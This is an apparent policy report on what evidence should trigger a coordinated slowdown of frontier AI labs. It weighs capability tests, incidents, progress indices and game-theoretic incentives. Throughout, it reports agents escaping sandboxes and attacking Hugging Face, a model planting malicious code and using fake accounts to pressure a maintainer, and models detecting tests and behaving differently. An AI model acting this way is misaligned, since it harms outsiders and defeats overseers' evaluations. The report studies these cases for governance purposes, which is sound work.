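# What evidence should trigger an industry-wide slowdown of frontier AI development

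## What is an industry-wide slowdown, and what would it mean to trigger one?

An industry-wide slowdown of frontier AI development is a deliberate reduction in how fast AI capabilities advance, by all the companies developing the most capable AI. A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that starts the slowdown when it is met. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies said publicly that development should go more slowly, and more than a thousand employees asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. However, there is no rule for what evidence should slow all the companies at once.

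People in the field call these companies frontier labs, though they are commercial firms, or parts of firms, with investors and products. The American labs mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They train models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Training at the frontier takes so much money and computing power that few organisations can attempt it, which makes a slowdown covering all of them practical enough to discuss.

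### What the tests measure

Much of the evidence for a slowdown would come from evaluations, which are structured tests of a model. They measure what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards hold.

A capability evaluation looks for the upper limit of what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that testers usually run it before the developer adds guardrails, and that they may retrain the model, reword their requests or wrap the model in extra software to get the most out of it. One example is an uplift study in biology, in which researchers give one group of people a frontier model and another group only web search, then ask both to complete steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups indicates how much danger the model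 adds. The Forum lists uplift studies separately because they measure people using a model and not the model by itself, but they still test ability.

Safeguard evaluations come later, once the guardrails are in place, and test whether a user can still get dangerous help. In biology, testers check how well the guardrails stop the model from giving out information that would help someone create a new pathogen. The results become outdated quickly, so the Forum recommends repeating the test whenever the developer trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system.

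How a system behaves is a separate matter from what it is able to do. Suppose that testers give an agent a routine office task and leave within its reach a password it has no permission to use. They already know that the agent can use the password, and they watch to see whether it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a risk analysis from October 2026, makes this distinction between ability and propensity, and adds that proof of an ability is by itself little help in predicting when a system will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

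A test of a model's capabilities sometimes also produces evidence about its behaviour. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that agents had taken sustained action against real people during a test of their hacking ability. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs the agents used those tools on real systems, which was more alarming than a score would have been.

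The three kinds of result call for different responses. If a safeguard fails, the developer may only need a better safeguard, and can hold the product back until it has one. A capability result shows how good the safeguards must be. Bad behaviour is harder to contain because it can do damage inside the lab before any customer uses the model. Testing has also become less dependable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. It warns that this problem, called evaluation awareness, could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release.

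### The four parts of a scheme

Any scheme for slowing down has four parts. The evidence is what people observe, such as a test result or an incident. The trigger is a rule, set in advance, for which observations count and how strong they must be. The action is what the labs do in response. The resumption condition, also set in advance, must be met before the labs may speed up again.

The British incident is a useful small-scale example. The evidence was the agents' conduct, and the action was a pause in the AI Security Institute's highest-risk cyber evaluations. The institute committed to tightening controls on internet access, monitoring tests as they run, and re-examining the design of the tests and their surroundings before resuming. It made these changes and restarted most of the work around the end of September. The institute appears to have decided to pause after the event rather than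 under a rule written beforehand.

An organisation acting alone can wait for evidence to arrive and then decide whether to slow down. Rival companies would find this much harder, because each would have to accept that a particular piece of news was bad enough to justify losing money, and trust its competitors to reach the same view. The main reason for wanting a trigger is that companies can argue over what evidence should count before anyone knows whom the answer will hurt.

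The labs already write something similar for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests each model for these capabilities and decides what to do next. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule applies. But each framework governs only one developer's decisions about its own models. If a lab finds that its newest model has crossed a threshold, its framework doesn't require anything of a competitor that may be a few weeks from the same result.

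A trigger can also fail, either by starting a slowdown when the danger is absent (a false alarm) or by not starting one when the danger is present (a missed alarm). Loosening the condition leads to fewer missed alarms but more false ones. Bengio and colleagues describe policymakers as facing a similar "evidence dilemma", since acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

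### Slowing or pausing, one lab or all of them

A lab slows down if it delays its next training run or waits before using a new model to build its successor. A pause is the most extreme slowdown, in which capabilities stop advancing. *Pacing*, a term that took hold in 2026, means deliberately controlling the speed of development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wants companies to take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

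Two labs acted on their own in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI with a temporary pause and Anthropic with a slowdown. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The company said it took this step "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It did so mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (the match between what a model pursues and what its makers intend). Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period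 between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones.

If only the leading lab stops, it delays the frontier by about the length of its lead. For example, if its nearest rival is three months behind and continues at the same speed, the rival catches up after three months and then moves ahead. The frontier is delayed by about three months however long the leader stays stopped, while the leader falls further behind. Amodei, quoted by Lotz, puts the usual gap between American frontier companies at no more than a few months, which is why he calls six weeks "very substantial". This estimate ignores the chance that rivals also slow down or follow the leader's example, but it shows why experts in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) doubt that any company can credibly slow down alone.

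The same reasoning applies between countries. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei concedes that democracies can slow by no more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects that have not slowed pull ahead. This report therefore uses "industry-wide" to mean all frontier labs in the jurisdictions concerned, which might be the United States alone, a group of democracies, or every country with a lab at the frontier.

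### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

The idea of slowing all labs at once first reached a wide public in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its 31,810 signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

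The proposal specified an action but no trigger, because its supporters thought the time for a pause had already come. It set a minimum length of six months but no condition for resuming. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation used in a training run as the measure. It stressed that other AI research and products already on the market could continue, and conceded that the governance measures FLI wanted would take longer than six months.

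No industry-wide pause followed. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, and his objection was "what would you do with the extra time?" He says the models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn much more from current models and would now make good use of an extra year or two. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than its first letter and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. This time it set two conditions for resuming development: broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It again set no trigger, since the ban was to begin at once.

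In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US for a way to pace AI development. Their short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. (Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 at the launch on 28 July, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later.) The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that society might need to buy time. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

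They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build those tools, and did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that labs should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

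In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went from wanting the option of a slowdown to wanting to use it. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he said had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. His second was an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that more capable agents behaving the same way could have caused a catastrophe. His argument combines evidence about behaviour with evidence about capability, which testers keep separate.

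Other lab heads agreed within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman soon added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. The article lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from President Trump as obstacles.

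Others distrusted the people calling for a slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their proposal was an attempt to capture the regulators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unrestrained race was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but pointed out that the man proposing to set the pace ran the company that was winning. Neither objection shows that slowing down would be wrong, but both matter for choosing triggers, because rivals will see a condition written for them by a leading lab as an attempt to gain a commercial advantage, however sound the evidence behind it.

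On 30 November the two leading companies each went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He also noted that a White House accord had backed outside evaluators inside the labs. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents, which any joint assessment of the evidence would need.

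The chiefs agree on slowing, but there is still no agreement on what evidence should start it. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. OpenAI stopped in September because an agent had escaped, while Anthropic delayed its training run even though, by Amodei's account, there had been no security incident and no credible concern of one. A third lab could not tell from those two decisions what finding would oblige it to slow down as well.

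## When does a danger found at one lab justify slowing all of them?

Most faults at one lab are no reason to stop its competitors. If a thief copies a model's weights, the lab that owns them has to find the leak and warn the people the thief might harm. Stopping training at other labs would not get the weights back. Other labs also don't need to stop if a sandbox fails because one lab misconfigured a firewall.

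Anyone arguing for slowing all labs has to show that the danger extends beyond the lab where it was found. Other labs may share its cause or be about to reach the same capability, the harm may fall on people outside the lab, or a lab that stops alone may only lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Each of these conditions supports the argument in a different way, and none is enough by itself.

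Incidents often have both local and shared causes. For an agent to escape, its sandbox must have a flaw and the agent must exploit it. The flaw is usually specific to one lab, but the tendency to exploit it may be common to models that several labs trained in similar ways. Investigators could test for this by running another lab's model in a copy of the failed sandbox. If that model also escaped, repairing the first lab's sandbox would leave most of the problem in place.

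### A cause that other labs share

In March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours, although no pipe had broken at any of them. The five were Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and two at Surry in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the same method at all of them to calculate earthquake stress on the pipes. The order came after engineers rechecking the pipes at Beaver Valley found large discrepancies between the results of the original computer program and those of a newer one.

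The program added forces incorrectly. Suppose that shaking in one direction loads a pipe with a force of +10 and shaking in another loads it with −8. The program kept the signs, so the forces nearly cancelled and left a total of 2. In a real earthquake, the two peaks may not cancel. An accepted method squares the forces, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum, which gives about 13. A pipe support designed for a load of 2 might fail under 13.

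The Commission let the country's other reactors, more than 60 of them, keep running. The next month it asked their owners whether they had used the same method. Each of the five could restart once its owner had redone the calculations and strengthened supports where necessary.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of waiting for a second case. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators later put part of the blame on the airline's maintenance. But every 737 MAX had flight-control software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued instructions for pilots and let the planes keep flying. That December, it estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't change the software.

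In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA waited until 13 March, when new satellite data showed that the flight had followed a similar path to the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

Both regulators stopped only one class of machines, so Airbus jets kept flying in 2019. They could limit the stop this way because they knew which machines had the defect. Nobody has a list of which AI models share a defect. Labs keep much of their training secret, and inspectors cannot look up a tendency to break out of tests as they can a component. Strictly, then, the two cases support slowing only the labs that share a defect. The argument for slowing every frontier lab also needs the premise that all of them probably have the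 defect, or that nobody can tell in time which ones do not.

Amodei makes roughly this argument about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that every frontier company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them" (his abbreviation for the incident). His main evidence is that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise describes several labs under scrutiny because their models escaped safeguards and sandboxes during testing. Like the second crash, these incidents make it harder to blame one operator.

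Amodei also fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offers no calculation for this in the essay.

How far his conclusion follows depends on what "act as if" requires. It could mean that each lab searches its own records for similar behaviour, tests its own sandboxes and reports what it finds. Suspicion of a shared cause is enough to justify that, as it was when the Commission questioned every reactor owner in 1979. Slowing down is a much greater burden, so it needs evidence that the other labs' models would behave similarly and that those labs might fail to contain them. A lab that searched and found nothing would have some reason to carry on, though a clean result is less reassuring than a recalculation of pipe stress, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave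 differently.

### Rivals close behind, and harm to outsiders

A dangerous capability, unlike a broken sandbox, is something competitors are trying to achieve. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If the American labs are only a few months apart, as Amodei believes, holding back Astra alone would delay that capability by a few months at most.

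Still, the other labs don't necessarily need to slow down. OpenAI itself responded by preparing stronger safeguards for release, and a rival with equally good safeguards could do the same. A rival needs to slow down only if it would reach the dangerous capability before its safeguards are ready. If it is three months from the threshold and five months from adequate safeguards, it needs to delay by at least two months. If the safeguards will take only two months, it doesn't need to slow down, although someone should check that it finishes them.

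Fortune (2026) reported that in the Hugging Face case, the victim detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A lab may therefore be slow to notice harm it causes to outsiders, and it may not pay for all of it. This gives governments a good reason to stop that lab, but by itself no reason to stop the others. When a chemical plant leaks, the authorities close that plant, and they close similar plants only if they suspect the same weakness there.

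When other labs carry the same danger, stopping one of them does little to reduce the total risk. Suppose each of five labs independently has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 9.6%, and stopping only the lab where the warning appeared reduces it to about 7.8%. That lab is probably riskier than the others, so stopping it would help more than these figures suggest, but most of the danger could still come from the others.

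### Why a lab may not stop alone

Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote in a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A toy model with invented numbers shows how this can happen even when every lab would like all of them to stop.

Two labs are level with each other, and each must stop or continue. The market is worth 100. They split it equally if they make the same choice, but a lab that continues alone takes 80 and leaves 20 for the other. The chance of a catastrophe is 30% if both continue, 20% if one does, and zero if both stop. A catastrophe costs each lab 100, whichever of them causes it. Subtracting the expected loss from each lab's share of the market gives these payoffs:

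| | Lab B stops | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stops** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **Lab A continues** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

A does better by continuing whether B stops (60 against 50) or continues (20 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 20 each, although they would get 50 each if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop doesn't solve it, because each lab gains by breaking the promise. A penalty of more than 20 for continuing would solve it, because each lab would then do better by stopping, whatever the other did.

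The result depends on how much a lab expects to lose in a catastrophe. If the loss is 200, a lab whose rival has stopped gets 50 by stopping too and 40 by continuing. A lab whose rival continues gets −20 by stopping and −10 by continuing. Each lab therefore does best by doing what the other does, and will stop if it has reliable proof that its rival has stopped. With these numbers, this holds for any loss between 150 and 300. Above 300, a lab does better to stop even if its rival continues.

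People who disagree about whether labs can slow voluntarily may therefore be disagreeing about how large the danger is, or how much of it the labs would bear. The table leaves out the public's losses. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so continuing may be in its interest even when it is not in society's.

Real labs also have more choices than the table shows. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A lab that leads by three months can stop for two weeks and still be ahead. The race argument is strongest against long stops, and against any stop by labs that are nearly tied.

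### Competitor clauses in the labs' own policies

The labs have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks, and Anthropic's position has changed the most. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could follow the safety procedures they required. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe.

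By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a footnote under which the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

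The version of July 2026, 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the statement that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the industry-wide recommendations. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It does promise to delay in two situations, both involving a model able to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

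- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

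Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is where the payoff table predicts the most trouble. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". If it goes ahead partly because others pose the same risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body.

OpenAI's clause is shorter and concerns safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a highly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer." OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists this among the changes made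 in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism. The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the competitor clause covers Critical systems too. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but was still applying the existing one to Astra in September.

Google DeepMind had taken a similar position by February 2025. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended some protections for the whole industry and warned that it might adopt them only if other organisations did too. The current version, 3.1, is still a company policy that no other lab has to follow (Google DeepMind, 2026).

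These clauses could matter beyond the firms that wrote them, because GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But they are of little use as triggers for a general slowdown. The Anthropic and OpenAI clauses can each give the company a reason to relax its own precautions when a rival is careless, and Anthropic's can also give it a reason to catch up when a rival has good protections. Neither company has a clause that obliges it to slow down after an accident at a competitor, though Amodei's "as if" seems to call for one.

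### The objection from careful labs

If one lab's accident stops every lab, a lab that spent heavily on containment has to stop along with the one that spent nothing. Critics can fairly say that this punishes careful labs and gives labs less reason to be careful. A lab that is falling behind might even welcome an accident that holds back the leaders.

This problem grows with the number of careless rivals. Suppose that better containment costs a lab 10 and cuts its yearly chance of a serious accident from 20% to 5%, while any stop costs it 100. If regulators stop only the lab that had the accident, containment saves that lab 15 on average, more than it costs. If any accident stops every lab, and the lab has one careless rival with a 20% yearly chance of an accident, containment lowers the chance of a stop from 36% to 24%. That saves 12 on average, so containment is still worthwhile. With four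 such rivals, containment lowers the chance only from 67% to 61%, which saves about 6, less than it costs.

One reply is that labs have a reason to watch each other if a danger at one can slow them all. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American reactor operators concluded that a bad accident at any plant could threaten them all. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect members' plants. For this to work in AI, labs would have to let outsiders see far more than they usually do.

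A government could also make the negligent lab compensate the others. Boeing compensated airlines for the grounding of their 737 MAX planes, so the airlines did not bear the whole cost. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants responsibility for harm from AI to be "apportioned based on fault". Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives do not align. Ordinary liability law is also unlikely to let a lab recover revenue it lost in a slowdown that a rival caused, so a scheme would probably need its own rule for this.

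Amodei argues that companies already gain commercially from being careful. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the payoff table, a reward of more than 20 for stopping would work as well as the penalty, but it is much less certain that recruits and customers would provide a reward that large during a long stop. Mowshowitz also objects that a race to match Anthropic's standards achieves too little if those standards are inadequate.

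The most convincing reply is to let a lab out of the slowdown once it shows that it doesn't have the defect, as the Commission did with each reactor. In the example with four careless rivals, a careful lab that could prove this at once would face only its own 5% chance of a stop, instead of 67% without containment. Containment would then lower its chance of a stop by about 62 percentage points, far more than when regulators stop only the lab at fault. The weakness of this reply is that proof would be harder for a lab than for reactor owners, who could redo a known calculation by an accepted method. A lab would have to show how its model behaves when the model isn't treating the situation as a possible test. Rivals would also scrutinize any exemption given to the lab already in the lead.

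## Which measurements could serve as a trigger, and how reliable are they?

A lab can comply with a trigger, or show that it should be exempt, only if someone can measure the trigger's condition. The candidates are dangerous capabilities, misaligned behaviour, failed safeguards, real incidents, and the speed of overall progress. Capability tests are the most developed, while measures of overall progress come closest to covering the whole frontier. For every candidate, the labs produce much of the data and would be harmed by a bad result.

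### Capability thresholds

Labs already test for dangerous capabilities before they release a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and loss of human control.

In biology, the most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which are slow because testers have to recruit participants and follow their work. But there can be a long time between the warning and any harm, because someone with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practice.

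Hacking ability is easier to score. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers ask an agent to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it either succeeds or fails. But a success gives little warning, because an agent that can break into a realistic simulation can probably break into a similar real network straight away. OpenAI had already built Astra when it concluded that the model had crossed the company's Critical threshold.

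The automation of AI research matters most for a slowdown because it would speed up progress in every other capability, but it is also the hardest to measure. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September. It gave the model tasks, including one based on training a small language model as fast as possible, and also used a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic researchers. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Part of the evidence therefore came from the company being tested, and METR's conclusion was a judgement without a score that could be used as a trigger.

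A threshold gives more warning the further it is set below the point of danger. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares stopping at the point of danger to braking at the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. A lower threshold addresses this objection. If labs need three months to agree on a slowdown and carry it out, the threshold has to be at least three months of progress below the point of danger.

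A lab that wants to stay under a threshold can test its model half-heartedly or keep outsiders from testing it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute. The release was in September, when AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its incident. A rule therefore has to cover models with no test result, and could treat them as having crossed the threshold.

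Rivals would also want to know exactly what the test is. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House has a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but decided not to publish it. Secrecy makes it harder for labs to train for a test, but it also stops competitors from checking that officials apply it equally. A government could publish the threshold and scoring method and keep only the questions secret.

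Even a reliable capability result describes only one model. It applies to the frontier as a whole only if other labs are close behind, which requires separate evidence.

### Misaligned behaviour, failed safeguards and incidents

Testers measure misaligned behaviour mainly by counting how often it occurs. After its incident in July 2026, AISI reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found 10 in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Of the 19 actions in those runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from 11% to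 35%. The rate could be very different under other conditions, because AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the usual cyber safeguards.

AISI (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning by recreating the evaluation in simulation, and found that the model's justifications were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.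 A trigger would need a similar rule, or labs could explain away almost any bad test result.

Misbehaviour can give early warning, because a weak model may show a bad tendency before it can do much damage with it. But a lab can train the behaviour away in situations that resemble the test without changing it elsewhere. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether this was due to better training or the models' awareness of being tested. The disagreement would matter a great deal if a rule allowed labs to speed up after an improved score. The count describes particular models in one set-up, although Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

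Failed safeguards are a weaker basis for an industry-wide trigger. A lab can make its safeguards look stronger than they are by giving testers little time. A failure also gives almost no warning, because the dangerous capability already exists, and the result applies only to one product as its developer configured it. Failures would justify a wider slowdown mainly if several labs had the same dangerous capability and none could safeguard it.

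Incidents persuade people more readily than test scores do, but they come late, and the number a lab reports depends on how thoroughly it searches. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which in August turned out to contain a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incident as severe.

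A less thorough lab would have reported three incidents, or none. A trigger that counts incidents would therefore reward labs for not looking, unless outsiders did the searching or the penalty for concealing an incident were larger than the penalty for having one. Westover sees a similar danger in rules that block models judged harmful, because companies would have less reason to run tests in which a model might misbehave, and so people would know less about frontier AI.

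### Indices of overall progress

A rule could track how capable frontier models are in general and how fast they are improving, instead of waiting for a particular danger. Single benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, measure this poorly because scores level off once models can answer nearly all the questions. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 86.4% in 2023. GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025, and scores have since stopped improving. *Understanding AI* explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorized the answer key can hardly score above 93%.

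The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. According to an explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a standard form of this method, a model of ability C has this expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

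Here a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When ability C equals difficulty D, the model scores 50%. It scores 88% when a(C − D) rises to 2, and 98% when it rises to 4. The same gain in ability adds 38 percentage points the first time and only 10 the second, which is why a nearly solved benchmark provides little information. Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit many scores. They can add harder benchmarks to the scale as models come close to solving the old ones, and a model does not need to take every test.

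ECI covers the whole frontier better than any single capability test because it compares models from different labs. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests using it to adjust limits on the labs, ideally with some private benchmarks to make it harder to game. However, a given score doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability in biology or hacking. A trigger written in ECI points would also have to specify the version, because the scale has changed. Epoch AI put the frontier's gain at about 0.6 units a year on an older scale, whereas *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) cites a current trend of 16.6 points a year.

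The rate of improvement could be the trigger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew 90% faster after April 2024. METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete grew 40% faster after October 2024. A threshold of 50% acceleration would therefore have triggered a slowdown if applied to the ECI, but not if applied to METR's measure.

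It is also unclear what accelerated. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, and that Anthropic's did not speed up by a similar factor until late 2025. If so, each lab accelerated once, and the frontier's pace can change when a faster lab takes the lead, even if no lab has changed its own pace.

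An acceleration also takes time to detect. Suppose each ECI score has a standard error of 2 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of nearly 3. The frontier usually gains about 4 points a quarter. If that rate doubled, the extra 4 points after one quarter would be hard to distinguish from noise. The extra 8 points after two quarters would be fairly clear, but by then the labs would have made a year's normal progress in six months.

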